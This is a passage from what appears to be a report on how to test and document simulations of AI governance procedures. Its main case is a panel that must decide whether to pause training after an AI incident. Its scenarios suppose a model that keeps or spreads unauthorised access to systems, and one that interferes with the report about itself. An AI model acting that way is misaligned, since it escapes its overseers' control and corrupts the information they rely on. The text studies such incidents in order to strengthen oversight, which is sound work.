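Prakash and colleagues state that there is also no deployment data yet from hospital AI agents governed under the framework introduced earlier, and they give this as their reason for using simulation. Their three synthetic hospitals have 150, 400 and 800 beds. The hospitals start with 4, 10 and 22 agents respectively and add an average of one, two and 3.5 a month. Each month the program draws failures of seven kinds at random. For example, an agent has an 8% base chance of drifting from its approved scope and a 5% chance of losing its responsible owner. The study simulates each hospital 1,000 times under each of the four governance conditions, for a total of 12,000 runs.

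After six months in the medium-sized hospital, the framework did better than the light version of a general risk framework on all seven measures. Staff revoked the credentials of retired agents in 3.1 days instead of 15.5, and there were 0.12 incidents per agent per month instead of 0.24.

Much of this advantage came from the inputs. Prakash and colleagues assumed that the framework, once fully working, would detect 78 to 92% of failures, depending on the kind, and that the light version would detect 25 to 50%. They also assumed that the framework's effectiveness would climb from 50% in the first month to 97% in the sixth, which averages 78%. Multiplying the framework's assumed detection rates by that average gives 61 to 72%. The paper reports "observed" detection rates of 62 to 74%, so the simulation largely reproduced its assumptions. The small excess may arise because the number of agents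 grows, so more failures occur in the later months, when the framework is more effective.

The statistical tests do not help with this. All 105 comparisons were significant at the 0.001 level, but with enough runs almost any difference built into a simulation becomes significant. Prakash and colleagues recognise this and emphasise effect sizes instead, but those depend on the same assumptions.

Prakash and colleagues' sensitivity tests are more useful. With 50% more failures and twice the growth in agents, the framework still cut incidents by 56% relative to no governance, compared with 60% in the standard case. But they describe no test that varied the detection rates assigned to the competing approaches, and the comparison depends most on those rates.

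The paper recommends two further checks but reports no results for either. One is to confirm that the averages stabilize as the runs accumulate, and the other is to vary the chance that the central control system fails.

The earlier figure of 80% for the benefit lost when adoption stalled seems too high, given the incident rates. With normal adoption, the medium-sized hospital had 0.111 incidents per agent per month. That was 60% below the rate without governance, which must therefore have been about 0.28. With stalled adoption the rate was 0.186, still a third below 0.28. Stalling therefore removed a little under half of the benefit, unless the 80% is based on a different measure of benefit. Adoption still matters a great deal, but a hospital should not plan around the 80% figure.

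One result did not follow obviously from the inputs. Without governance, a rise in the share of agents without an owner tended to precede more incidents in the medium-sized hospital (a correlation of 0.60), but the correlation was negative in the large hospital. The paper suggests that incidents there had reached a ceiling while the number of ownerless agents kept rising. If so, a warning sign that works in one hospital could mislead managers in a larger one. A hospital can check this against its own records.

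### Grading both cases

The next table applies NASA's levels to both cases. For the pause panel, it gives the highest level that a well-funded software study could plausibly reach before the panel's first use. For the healthcare simulation, it gives the level that the published paper supports. Another grader might set some of these one level higher or lower.

| Factor | Pause panel: highest level before first use | Healthcare simulation |
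|---|---|---|
| Data pedigree | 2 | 0 |
| Verification | 4 | 0 |
| Validation | 2 | 0 |
| Technical review of development | 4 | 0 |
| Management of development | 4 | 0 |
| Use assessment | 1 | 1 |
| Input pedigree | 2 | 0 |
| Uncertainty | 3 | 1 |
| Robustness | 4 | 2 |
| Technical review of use | 4 | 0 |
| Management of use | 4 | 0 |

The zeros for the healthcare simulation mean that the paper contains too little evidence. The work itself may have been careful, since Prakash and colleagues were not writing for NASA and may have run checks they didn't describe. They supplied their code and fixed the random seed, so others can repeat the runs, but this earns no level without documented tests of the code or defined roles. The data and inputs score 0 because the paper presents the important values as assumptions, with no source to trace. Prakash and colleagues discussed the draft framework informally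 with people who run hospital technology, but those conversations concerned the framework's practicality, and the paper mentions no check of the simulation's structure.

The simulation scores 1 for uncertainty because the main sources are listed in words. The 95% confidence intervals cover only the chance variation between runs, not the much larger doubt about whether the assumed values are right. The simulation scores 2 for robustness because the sensitivity tests quantify how a few parameters affect the results.

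The use assessment of 1 applies to comparing governance approaches under stated assumptions. It would be 0 for a hospital that wanted to predict its own incident rate. The paper mostly respects this limit and describes its results as model-based projections, although it also calls the study an empirical evaluation. A hospital could reasonably use the simulation to decide what to measure first, and detection rates would be a good choice.

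Without any field data, a careful, well-funded team could reach level 3 or 4 on seven of the factors in the pause panel's column, because those factors concern the quality of the checking. The other four (data pedigree, validation, use assessment and input pedigree) concern the connection between the simulation and the world, so they stay at 1 or 2 however hard the team works.

### Why the grades should not be averaged

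The panel's eleven levels average 3.1 out of 4. This average is misleadingly high, because excellent record-keeping cannot make up for a guess about how managers behave. NASA advises against combining the factors, or even comparing one with another, because they measure largely independent things.

Singh and colleagues propose a weakest-link rule instead. They grade evidence on fifteen dimensions as absent, weak, moderate or strong, always in relation to a stated claim. A claim D can then be no stronger than the worst grade among the dimensions it needs:

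L(D) = min e(d), taken over every dimension d that is relevant to D,

where e(d) is the grade on dimension d and L(D) is the most that the evidence can support. One of their examples is a program that detects attacks on a physical test plant for water treatment. The evidence is strong on how much the researchers could observe, on containment and on the realism of the network. But the attacks may not resemble those a different plant would face, and nobody has shown that the results transfer. The claim that the program protects another plant is therefore weak, and more runs on the test plant would not improve it. A narrower claim, about how the program behaved on the plant where it ran, no longer depends on that transfer.

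The rule also gives a sensible answer for the pause panel, but it treats a "weak" on one dimension as equivalent to a "weak" on another, the kind of comparison NASA warns against. A separate threshold for each factor gives similar protection without that assumption. A drafting committee choosing a deadline might accept level 1 or 2 for validation. A minister who needs to rely on the panel might insist on level 3, and then no software study could qualify before the panel exists, whatever its other grades.

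### A sound simulation that nobody believes, and the reverse

Grades inform a reader's judgement, but the reader can still get it wrong. *[In]Credible Models* separates a model's validity from its perceived credibility, because people may distrust a valid model or trust an invalid one. Following earlier writers, the paper classes rejecting a valid model as a type I error, or the builder's risk, and relying on an invalid one as a type II error, or the user's risk.

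An example of the second error is a fisheries model that overestimated how fast cod reproduce. Officials trusted it, fleets overfished, and the North Atlantic cod population nearly collapsed. The user's error is probably also the worse one for an emergency procedure, since people may discover it only when the panel fails. The builder's error can also do harm, because a committee that dismisses a sound study showing that absences cripple the panel may never appoint substitutes.

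*[In]Credible Models* recommends that modellers reduce the builder's risk by writing a plan for verification and validation at the start and updating it with every test, result and design change. Where data are missing, the plan can rely on sensitivity tests, structured expert interviews and checks on whether the simulation reaches its results by a plausible route. To reduce the user's risk, the paper recommends accreditation, in which people independent of the builders decide whether a simulation is acceptable for a specific purpose. Accreditation seems to be rare in civilian government. A review of agent-based models used in policy since 2000 found no mention of a public administration formally assessing a model's quality before using it.

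The paper illustrates accreditation with an invented city that is deciding whether to close its schools in a pandemic. The city appoints an epidemiologist, a sociologist and an expert in agent-based modelling, none of them close to the modellers. Before anyone builds the simulation, they specify the tests they want. They compare the simulation with current knowledge and judge whether it suits the decision, but don't try to establish that it is correct. A similar group for the pause panel would need someone who has worked in an AI company during an incident, because the weakest assumptions concern what happens there.

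Borrowing such procedures calls for caution. The accreditation framework in *[In]Credible Models* is itself a governance procedure that has not yet been field-tested. The paper also reports Duong's objection that military practice, where accreditation has its longest history, does not fully suit social systems. Models for military training tend to represent processes that people already understand, whereas social models often explore events that nobody foresaw. Subject experts also may not know enough about simulation to judge one by eye.

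The panel's designers could nevertheless adopt one part of the Coast Guard's procedure immediately. When the Coast Guard approves a simulation for continuing use, it limits how far the simulation may change and requires a new decision if a change exceeds those limits. Under such a rule, if the drafters later shortened the panel's deadline from 72 hours to 48, they could no longer cite a study accredited for the longer deadline.

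## Scenario coverage

Scenario coverage is the share of a stated set of situations that a study's runs include. Researchers can carefully build, document and accredit a study of the 72-hour deadline and still test the deadline only on easy incidents. If a paper reports "40 scenarios" without stating the full set of situations, readers cannot tell whether the 40 differed in anything that matters.

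Nobody can list every situation the pause panel might face. Designers can instead choose the factors they expect to matter and divide each into a few levels. Four factors with three levels each will do for an illustration:

- **Severity:** the model has lost its unauthorised access (contained), still has it (ongoing), or is reaching further systems (spreading).
- **Cooperation:** the company is open, slow or obstructive.
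- **Information:** the panel's information is complete, patchy or misleading.
- **Outside pressure:** there is none, it comes from the press, or it comes from a government that wants training to continue.

These levels make 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 combinations, and each scenario is one combination with a story written around it.

Covering these combinations is different from validating the simulation for them. A software simulation can run all 81 in a few seconds, even if there is no evidence that any of its results would match what happens in reality.

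### Nine runs for 81 combinations

The 12 single conditions are the easiest to cover, because three runs are enough: one with every factor at its first level, one with every factor at its second and one with every factor at its third. But an obstructive company would then appear only alongside misleading information and government pressure, so nobody would learn how a panel with good information copes with an obstructive company.

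Covering every pair of conditions avoids this. Four factors can be paired in six ways, and each pairing has nine pairs of levels, making 54 in total. Each run covers six of these, so nine runs can cover all 54 if no pair repeats. Statisticians call such a set of runs an orthogonal array. A software-testing tutorial from SBA Research (2019) gives a nine-run array for three factors, and a fourth can be added without more runs.

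| Run | Severity | Cooperation | Information | Outside pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Contained | Open | Complete | None |
| 2 | Contained | Slow | Patchy | Government |
| 3 | Contained | Obstructive | Misleading | Press |
| 4 | Ongoing | Open | Patchy | Press |
| 5 | Ongoing | Slow | Misleading | None |
| 6 | Ongoing | Obstructive | Complete | Government |
| 7 | Spreading | Open | Misleading | Government |
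| 8 | Spreading | Slow | Complete | Press |
| 9 | Spreading | Obstructive | Patchy | None |

Designers who picked nine scenarios by instinct would probably have left out runs 6 and 7, which look odd at first. In run 6, the company is obstructive but the panel's information is complete, perhaps because the contractor whose computers run the training has handed over its records. In run 7, the company is open but misleads the panel because its own engineers have misunderstood the incident.

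The array is much weaker on combinations of three conditions. There are 108 such triples and each run contains four, so the nine runs cover 36. If the panel fails only when three particular conditions coincide, and every triple is equally likely to be the one that causes the failure, the runs have a one in three chance of revealing it. They miss the most alarming triple, which combines a spreading incident, an obstructive company and misleading information. The designers could add it as a tenth run, or use a larger array of 27 well-chosen runs that covers every triple exactly once.

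The number of runs is a poor guide to coverage. Suppose another team also runs 27 scenarios, using every combination of severity, information and pressure, but always with an open company. That is three times as many scenarios as in the nine-run design, but they cover fewer of the pairs.

| Design | Single conditions (of 12) | Pairs (of 54) | Triples (of 108) | Full combinations (of 81) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
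| 3 runs, one for each level | 12 | 18 | 12 | 3 |
| 9 runs, as above | 12 | 54 | 36 | 9 |
| 27 runs, company always open | 10 | 36 | 54 | 27 |
| 27 well-chosen runs | 12 | 54 | 108 | 27 |

These shares are percentages of combinations, not of future incidents. Nine of 81 combinations is 11%, but those nine could account for half of all real incidents or almost none, and nobody has the records to determine which.

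If the panel fails in run 7, any one of the four conditions could be the cause, or several of them together. To find out which, researchers have to change one condition at a time and repeat the run. If the panel still fails when the government stays silent, government pressure was not needed to produce the failure.

### How many conditions a failure needs

Whether nine runs are enough depends on how many conditions usually have to coincide to cause a failure. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, analysed 329 error reports from a large NASA data system and compared them with earlier studies of other software. No failure in any of these systems needed more than six conditions. In recalled medical devices, testing all pairs of settings would have detected 97% of the flaws, and none needed more than four conditions. More than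 70% of the documented failures in an early web browser and an early web server needed only one or two.

Some famous failures were simpler still. On the USS Yorktown, a zero in one database field crashed the network and disabled the whole ship.

Testing every pair of conditions is not always enough. In planning software for a NASA spacecraft, such tests exposed over 80% of some kinds of bug but only about half of the bugs in the engine and the interface. *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, a page from NIST, the US standards institute where Kuhn works, therefore recommends covering all combinations of four to six conditions, though it adds that even this can't guarantee finding every defect. According to NIST's *Our Research Program*, later work on thousands of failure reports still found no failure that involved more than six interacting variables.

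There are good reasons not to apply the figure of six to institutions, although some of their failures, such as the absence of four panel members, are clearly simple.

Kuhn and colleagues say their argument holds only if the variables have a small number of separate values and the software's behaviour does not depend on complex sequences of events. Neither condition holds for the panel. "Obstructive" covers both a company that loses emails and one that sues, and success against one is little evidence of success against the other. The order of events also matters a great deal. A correction to the company's report may be harmless if it arrives before the vote and disastrous if it arrives an hour after.

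People also behave less consistently than programs. Suppose a particular combination of three conditions defeats the panel only half the time, because the outcome depends on who speaks first. The chance that nine runs expose the failure then drops from one in three to one in six. Repeating the runs would help, but nine full rehearsals at 96 hours each already take 36 days.

The evidence behind the software finding is also incomplete, because only 109 of the 342 medical recalls contained enough detail to count the conditions. No comparable collection of failures exists for emergency panels. Covering every pair is a sensible minimum for the panel, mainly because it takes relatively few tests, but it does not justify calling the testing exhaustive.

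### Steps of the procedure and hostile participants

A study can cover all 54 pairs and still leave much of the procedure untested. The panel's rules have at least five points where events can go one of two ways: the report arrives on time or late, all the members take part or some don't, the panel votes to stop or to continue, the company obeys a stop order or doesn't, and the panel later lifts the order or keeps it. If the panel votes to continue in all nine runs, at least five of these ten branches remain untried, because the runs never test the stop order, the company's response to it or the rule for lifting it. Researchers should therefore count branches separately from pairs and, where necessary, start some runs with a stop order already in force.

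Hostile behaviour needs separate treatment because it doesn't fit on a scale from low to high. A hostile participant looks for the easiest way round the rules. A company might meet the 24-hour deadline with a 2,000-page report that mentions the vital fact once. It might discourage staff from writing down that they have "recognised" anything. Anyone who wants training to continue needs only to keep four members away, and might do so with a well-timed challenge to their independence.

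Designers can list each participant, what that participant might want, and the moves the rules leave open, then report which of those moves anyone tried in the simulation. The list will be better if outsiders who want the procedure to fail write much of it.

*EmbodiedGovBench* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for robots, uses a similar approach. It starts from scenario templates and then disturbs them, for example by degrading a robot's sensors, upgrading one of its components or restricting an action it can perform. Its measures include how quickly a human can take over. The templates would transfer easily to committees, although the benchmark's seven dimensions concern the control of machines. Any of the nine runs above could be repeated with a member replaced halfway through, or with the company's lawyer demanding an extension. Qin and colleagues state that their dimensions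 do not cover every possible concern.

### Finding the region where a procedure fails

With a fast software simulation, researchers can do thousands of runs instead of choosing a few in advance, then look for what the failures have in common. Benjamin Bryant and Robert Lempert set out a method for this, called scenario discovery, in 2010. Bryant describes its aim in *Supporting Robust Decisions with Classification and Data-Mining Algorithms* (2009) as identifying sets of plausible future conditions in which a policy may have unacceptable results, so that decision-makers can hedge against them. In the sequence shown in Lempert's slides for Cambridge Judge Business School (2020), analysts stress-test a proposed policy over many plausible futures, mark where it misses its goals, and use an algorithm to find simple regions that contain the misses.

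The usual algorithm starts with the whole space and repeatedly removes a thin slice, chosen to raise the proportion of failures in what remains. Three measures describe the resulting region. Its density is the share of cases inside it that are failures. Its coverage is the share of all failures that lie inside it. Its interpretability is how easily a person can understand it, which falls as the definition involves more factors. This coverage differs from scenario coverage because it is a share of the failures found, not of the situations tried. A study that uses both terms should distinguish them.

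As an invented example, suppose the panel fails in 12 of the 81 combinations, and eight of those failures are among the nine combinations with an obstructive company and misleading information. That region has a density of 89% (eight of nine) and a coverage of 67% (eight of 12). The drafters might widen it to all 27 combinations with misleading information. If these contain 11 of the failures, coverage rises to 92%, but density drops to 41%. The narrow region would suggest a specific remedy, such as letting the panel obtain records directly from the contractor. The wider region includes more of the failures, but the drafters would be looking for problems in many situations where the panel copes well.

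EMA Workbench's software guide *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python* works through a real data set of 882 runs, 89 of which are cases of interest. The first region the algorithm finds contains 45 runs, all of them cases of interest. Its density is therefore 100%, but its coverage is only 51%, because it misses the other 44 cases. It also restricts six factors at once, more than most committees could keep in mind. Density, coverage and interpretability often compete in this way, according to the course slides *Scenario discovery*.

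Analysts used one such scenario to compare strategies for supplying farms and cities in California's 2013 water plan, according to the website Uncertain Futures. The method could help the panel choose situations for the few full rehearsals, though it can only find failures in what the simulation includes.

### What vehicle regulators require

Regulators of driverless vehicles have had to write legally binding rules on scenarios and simulation. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), approval of a fully automated vehicle depends on its operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions for which the maker designed it. People can judge scenario coverage against these stated conditions.

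The regulation distinguishes nominal scenarios (ordinary traffic), critical scenarios (such as heavy rain or an unexpected event) and failure scenarios (in which a component breaks). It supplies a minimum set, from lane changes to toll stations. In one, a vehicle travelling at up to 60 km/h must avoid hitting an unobstructed pedestrian who crosses at 5 km/h or less. The manufacturer must generate further scenarios to cover reasonably foreseeable critical situations, and document how it did so. The values it uses shouldn't be limited to those already recorded in databases. The manufacturer's safety analysis must also cover foreseeable misuse, deliberate tampering and cyberattacks.

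The approval authority, not the manufacturer, chooses the combinations of speed, target and road curvature for the tests, and records them so that others can repeat the set-up. The regulation requires "sufficient test coverage" but gives no percentage, although assessors may set minimum thresholds. The manufacturer must also show that the vehicle is safe in untested conditions that could occur within its domain.

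Manufacturers may use simulation, especially for situations that are hard to create on a track, if they show that its results correspond to physical tests. But approval "may not be based solely on computer simulations", and the authority must conduct or witness a list of tests on a track or road. These are the provisions as adopted in 2022, and the European Commission has since amended the annex that contains them.

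The United Nations has taken a similar approach. On 24 June 2026, a forum of its Economic Commission for Europe adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The regulation requires manufacturers to make a safety case, a documented argument that the system is safe enough. A companion text, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a new UN Global Technical Regulation* (2026), calls for virtual, track and real-world testing, followed by monitoring after the vehicles are in use. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal to explain 8.3.3.1. of the draft UN Regulation* (2026) describes the European Commission's proposed explanation of how assessors should choose scenarios for their own confirmatory tests. Under this explanation, assessors may start from the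 claims in the manufacturer's safety case and test inside the design domain, at its boundary or beyond it.

The panel's designers could copy the stated domain, the minimum set of scenarios, the outsider who picks the values, and some runs at the edge. But they have no equivalent of the test track, and vehicle regulators accept simulated results partly because somebody can drive the same car through some of the same scenarios and compare. The precedent therefore supports careful scenario coverage, but not approving a procedure on simulation alone.

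### A stress test of five universities

The closest published example for an AI governance procedure is *Stress-testing university AI governance* (Poudyal, 2026), which checked on paper whether 133 public documents from five universities in Western Australia contained usable answers to 15 scenarios. It is not a simulation in the strict sense, because nobody acted out the scenarios.

The scenarios fall into five families: assessment, representation and identity, collaboration, research, and AI systems built permanently into the institution. Each family covers three degrees of autonomy. In augmentation, the AI helps a person who stays in control. In delegation, it carries out a task and the person reviews the result. In autonomous substitution, it acts with standing authority and little review. In one family, for instance, the AI first assists a student privately in a lecture, then attends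 in the student's place, and finally represents the student in an appeal.

Poudyal gave each scenario up to two points on each of eight criteria, including its evidence base, plausibility and difference from the others. To be retained, a scenario needed at least 12 of the 16 points and no zeros, and all those retained scored 15 or 16. He fixed the scenarios, documents and decision rules on 20 July 2026, before judging any case, which prevented him from adjusting them to the results.

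A case counted as governed only if the documents named someone with authority to decide and also provided criteria, a procedure and a means of review. A case missing any of these did not count, however strong the documents were on the others. Of the 75 cases, 20 met this standard.

| Degree of AI autonomy | Governed cases | Indeterminate cases |
|---|---|---|
| Augmentation | 16 | 9 |
| Delegation | 4 | 21 |
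| Autonomous substitution | 0 | 25 |

The most common fault was an authority gap, which occurred in 50 cases. The documents always named some responsible role but did not give that person enough criteria or process to decide the case. Rules on assessment worked best. Rules on representation and identity failed in all 15 cases, even for private help in a lecture. No two current documents directly contradicted each other.

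The overall failure rate of 73% depends on the choice of scenarios as well as on the universities. A third of the cases involve autonomous substitution, and all of these failed. Without them the rate would be 60%, and for augmentation alone it would be 36%. The decline in governed cases from one degree to the next is more informative, but it was not the same in every family. In collaboration, research and built-in systems, governed cases fell from 14 of 15 at augmentation to none at delegation. Representation and identity had no governed cases at any degree, and in assessment the number rose from two to four before falling to zero. Each family has only one scenario at each degree, so a badly chosen scenario could distort that family's result.

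The rise in the assessment family suggests that testing only the hardest cases can miss problems in milder ones. At least two universities had a complete answer for an AI that produces the assessed work but not for one that helps with a draft, possibly because a ban is easier to write than a limited permission. Similarly, a panel that copes with a spreading incident might struggle with a contained one, where its members disagree about whether the rules apply.

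Poudyal states seven limitations. The method measures public documents at one moment, not what staff would do. Universities may have internal procedures that he couldn't see. Five institutions in one state don't represent Australia. One person wrote, coded and audited every case. The scenarios depend on the evidence available when he fixed them. The strict thresholds need outside validation, and the five families don't cover every possible future. He also describes the screening as a check that the scenarios followed his protocol, not as external validation. The most useful next step would probably be to give the same 15 scenarios to university staff and compare their decisions with the documents.

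### Situations nobody thought of

A study can report 100% coverage of its scenario space and still omit the condition that proves decisive in a real emergency. If designers overlook a factor, they also overlook every combination that includes it. They can make this gap smaller and more visible, but no choice of simulation runs can eliminate it.

Designers can ask outsiders to write some of the scenarios, then use the overlap to estimate roughly how many are missing. Suppose the designers list 20 ways the procedure could fail, outsiders independently list 15, and five appear on both lists. The designers thought of a third of the outsiders' ideas. If they also thought of a third of all possible failures, there are about 60, and the two lists together contain only 30. The true number is probably higher, because people with similar backgrounds tend to think of the same things. An emergency-room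 manager or a former company lawyer may therefore be more useful here than another machine-learning specialist.

Some scenarios should also stay hidden from the people drafting the rules. Drafters who know every scenario can fix the rules for each one without improving them in general. If the panel fails in two of 20 scenarios the drafters have seen and nine of 20 they haven't, the rules probably fit the examples too closely. Once the drafters have revised the rules in response to the hidden scenarios, somebody has to write a new hidden set.

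The study should list what it excludes and why. For the panel, the list might include two incidents at once, a company whose computers are all abroad, a bribed member, and a model that interferes with the report about itself. Any upper limit the study estimates for the panel's failure rate applies only to the situations the study covered.

A list of the situations a study did not cover can inform the procedure's rules as well as the study's write-up. When a driverless vehicle reaches the limits of its design domain, it can stop in a safe place. The pause panel has no equivalent, since training continues by default. Its drafters could add a rule that if an incident falls outside the situations the study covered, training stops until the panel has met.

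## Logs and reproducible records

Readers can see which runs a study included from its list of scenarios and exclusions, but they need the logs to judge what happened in those runs. With a good log, an outsider can reconstruct each decision, including what the decision-maker knew at the time, and can separate what the procedure did from what the organisers did. The outsider can also rerun the simulation, or at least recompute its results, and find any runs that the organisers dropped. A transcript of the panel's discussion is not enough, because it leaves out who had read which document and what the facilitator said outside the discussion.

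### What to record

| Field | Example from a pause-panel study | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Plan and success criteria, dated before the first run | Success means a vote to stop within 72 hours whenever the incident is ongoing | Organisers choose criteria that the results happen to meet |
| Scenario text and version | Report, version 1, which wrongly says the incident is over | Readers compare runs that used different wording |
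| Players | Member 4 is a retired air-traffic controller; two researchers play the company | A player's skill looks like a strength of the rules |
| Information available at each moment | Member 4 opened the report in hour 3 and never opened its annex | Nobody can tell poor judgement from missing information |
| Messages | Sender, recipient, time and full text | Private influence stays hidden |
| Decisions and stated reasons | Two members vote to stop because an account is still active | A lucky decision looks like a sound one |
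| Organisers' interventions | Hints, clarifications, extensions and technical help | The procedure gets credit for the organisers' work |
| Errors | The video link failed for two hours | A technical fault looks like a slow panel |
| Abandoned runs | Run 4 ended in hour 30 because two players fell ill | Failures disappear from the total |
| Analysis code | The program that turns votes into success rates | Nobody can check the arithmetic |

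Records of runs with language models need four more fields: the exact model version, the full prompts, the settings and the random seeds (the numbers that start a program's random draws). A seed makes only part of such a run repeatable. In *LaMET-Agent* (2026), a system for physics calculations, the seed fixes the numerical steps, but a new request to the language model may still return a different choice. To reproduce a result, users therefore have to write the model's earlier choices into the run's settings first.

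### A hint in hour 59

The following invented extract comes from a rehearsal in which the incident is ongoing and the company's report is misleading. Hours count from when the panel receives the report. For each entry by the organisers or the people playing the company, the last column gives the line of the scenario script that authorised it.

| Entry | Hour | From | To | Content | Script |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
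| 1 | 0:00 | Company | Panel | Report, version 1: "The model's access has ended." | Line 1 |
| 187 | 58:30 | Chair | Panel | Trial vote: 3 to stop, 4 to continue. Majority's reason: access has ended | |
| 188 | 59:05 | Organiser | Member 4 | "Have you checked the accounts that software uses?" | None |
| 189 | 59:20 | Member 4 | Company | Requests records for all software accounts | |
| 193 | 63:45 | Company | Panel | Records show one account still active | Line 9, on request only |
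| 201 | 66:10 | Panel | Company | Final vote: 5 to stop, 2 to continue. Members 4 and 6 changed their votes, citing the active account | |

In a summary, this run would count as a success because the panel stopped the training with almost six hours to spare. Entry 188 in the log is the only unscripted message from an organiser. Member 4 asked for the records 15 minutes after it. Nobody had asked for them in the previous 59 hours, and both members who changed their votes cited what the records contained.

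The panel might still have succeeded without the hint, since thirteen hours remained and somebody might have thought of the accounts. With software agents, researchers could restore the simulation to entry 187 and continue without the hint, but human players would remember it, so the organisers would need a new panel. Until then, they should report results with and without the runs that included unscripted hints. For example, if the panel stopped training in seven of nine runs, and the only two runs with hints were among those seven, it succeeded in five of the seven unaided runs.

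The extract is useful only because somebody recorded the hint. An organiser who gives a hint is badly placed to judge whether it mattered, so someone else should record everything the organisers tell the players.

### Recomputing, replaying and rerunning

*OptionWorld* (2026), a benchmark for language models as long-term personal assistants, allows two checks without new model calls. Readers can rebuild the tables from stored scores, or replay the recorded actions through an archived simulator to see whether it returns the same responses. A rerun is more demanding because the players or models have to act again. If it gives a different result, the original result may still have been recorded correctly.

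Studies should state which checks their records allow. *Measurement Boundaries in LLM Financial Agent Evaluation* (2026) states that readers can reanalyse 1,800 recorded outcomes but cannot regenerate them. *ReguSim* (2026), a test of how well language-model agents apply financial rules, discloses that the raw responses from its earlier experiments are incomplete. For one set of 800 cases, readers can analyse group totals but can replay only the logged subsets.

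It is hard to prove that a study's plan preceded its data. Many studies publish a digest of each file, a short code computed from its contents that changes if anyone edits the file. But *Measurement Boundaries in LLM Financial Agent Evaluation* concedes that its digests don't prove this, because its authors could have rewritten them and no third party had dated them. In *LLM-IDEA* (2026), each run record includes the prediction made beforehand, but readers have to ask for the project history that would confirm that the prediction came first. The pause panel's organisers could easily avoid the problem by depositing the plan with an outside archive that dates it.

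Organisers can make dropped runs visible by numbering every planned run before starting. *Evaluating Governed LLM-Driven ML Experimentation* (2026) gives each slot in its trial budget an identifier, so a missing trial would leave a gap. Failed attempts also belong in the record. *LLM-IDEA* reports four runs that hit their spending limit, and *Measurement Boundaries in LLM Financial Agent Evaluation* keeps the text of nine responses that its software couldn't read.

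An auditor can later use the digests to check that nobody has changed the files. An audit of all 12 run files behind the results in *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory* (2026) recomputed their digests and record counts, and all 12 matched. A match is good evidence against later tampering, but it cannot show that the files were complete to begin with.

### ODD, TRACE and STRESS

Anyone who wants to rerun a software simulation also needs a description of the model. The most widely adopted standard for agent-based models is ODD, short for Overview, Design concepts and Details. Grimm, Railsback and colleagues (2020), in *The ODD Protocol for Describing Agent-Based and Other Simulation Models*, set out its seven elements:

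1. the model's purpose, and the patterns used to judge it;
2. its entities, the variables that describe them, and its scales of time and space;
3. its processes and the order in which they happen;
4. its design concepts, such as how agents adapt;
5. its starting conditions;
6. its input data;
7. its submodels, in full detail.

For the pause panel, the second element would list each member and whether that member is reachable. The third would specify the order in which the program handles a correction to the company's report and the final vote when both fall in the same simulated hour. If the program counts the vote first, the members decide on the uncorrected report, and a reader who rebuilt the model with the correction first could get a different result.

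Grimm and colleagues admit that many ODD descriptions are too incomplete to rebuild the model from, often because modellers describe the model they have in mind, and their motto is "Describe what the program does, not what you think the model does". Full descriptions typically run to five or ten pages and often end up in supplements, where reviewers may read them less carefully. *VISA* (2026) also objects that ordinary prose is too open to interpretation, and proposes a more structured format that machines could use. *YuLan-OneSim* (2025) uses ODD at the design stage. A language model prompts the user for anything missing from a proposed simulation, then writes the ODD description from which the system builds the simulation.

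TRACE is broader than ODD and includes it. *Towards better modelling and decision support* (Grimm, Augusiak and colleagues, 2014) describes TRACE as covering how modellers developed, tested and analysed a model. *Keeping modelling notebooks with TRACE* recommends a running notebook, like a laboratory scientist's, from which modellers later compile the TRACE document. The notebook for a pause-panel model might record that an early version let members vote twice, and when somebody fixed it. NASA's 2024 revision similarly requires teams to record the data and software used in development and to track defects.

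*Strengthening the reporting of empirical simulation studies* (2018) introduced STRESS, three 20-item checklists for reporting simulation studies. One is for agent-based models, one is for system dynamics, which models stocks and flows, and one is for discrete-event simulation, which suits queues and deadlines.

All three standards are worth using for a software study of the panel, but they mainly cover the model and its analysis. A study could follow them closely and still have no record of a hint in hour 59 of one run. They also fit tabletop exercises poorly, so organisers of such exercises could use the *Reporting guidelines for health care simulation research*, which extend existing checklists for clinical trials and observational studies.

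### From a reported number back to a file

In *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks*, Bin Tareaf (2026) simulated societies of 100 language-model agents with assigned personalities, who argued about politics on an invented social network. The supplement includes a results ledger, in which each row gives a quantity, its value, the section where it appears and the data file it came from. Another table gives the number of runs in each of 19 sets of experiments, and the counts add up to the stated total of 991.

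The ledger has already helped catch an error. In the published prompts, each request for an agent's private opinion included a reminder of its previous answer and of the average opinion in its feed. Bin Tareaf repeated some experiments without these reminders, and seven of 36 effects changed sign. The supplement's text gives the rank correlation between the two sets of effects as 0.729, but the ledger gives 0.620. The supplement prints all 36 pairs, so anyone can recompute the correlation and confirm that it is 0.620. A similar check on a second experiment gives 0.979, which matches the ledger rather than the text's 0.975. The first error matters more because it makes the results look less dependent on the wording of the question than they were.

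The records have gaps too. According to the supplement, the ledger lists every quantity quoted in the article, but it has only 20 rows and omits some quoted correlations. Bin Tareaf analysed 991 runs, but more evidently took place, because some other counts in the supplement come from runs outside the experimental design. A ledger also can't reveal contradictions in the prose. In one section, Bin Tareaf withdraws an earlier suggestion that the effects weaken in larger models, but he still relies on it when discussing limitations.

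He handles exclusions more openly. He left out two of the six language models because they did not respond properly to the personality instructions, and he states that one of them would otherwise appear to contradict a main finding. He includes that model's results in the supplement, so readers can judge the exclusion. It may deserve a close look, because the supplement describes only the test that removed the other model as pre-specified.

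Even a perfect log can show only what happened in the simulation, not whether the simulation resembles the field. Bin Tareaf writes that nothing in his study establishes how human societies behave. He also logged the personality that agents expressed in their posts, but the scoring program mainly detected the vocabulary it was built around, so he did not report those scores as a finding. Similarly, the pause panel's log could record to the minute how an invented company responded without providing evidence that a real company would do the same.

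### Rebuilding one case on demand

Organisers may not discover that their logs are incomplete until somebody tries to use them. *Effective AI Oversight Through Proof Drills*, by technology manager Kostakis Bouzoukas (The Regulatory Review, March 2026), proposes a way to check. In a proof drill, an organisation takes one recent, real case in which AI influenced the outcome and reconstructs it from its records, in a form that an independent reviewer can follow from start to finish.

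The file has to contain four kinds of record:

- a timestamped trail of the input, the AI's output, any human edits and the action taken;
- the version of the system then in force, with its instructions and settings;
- the information that shaped the outcome, and where it came from;
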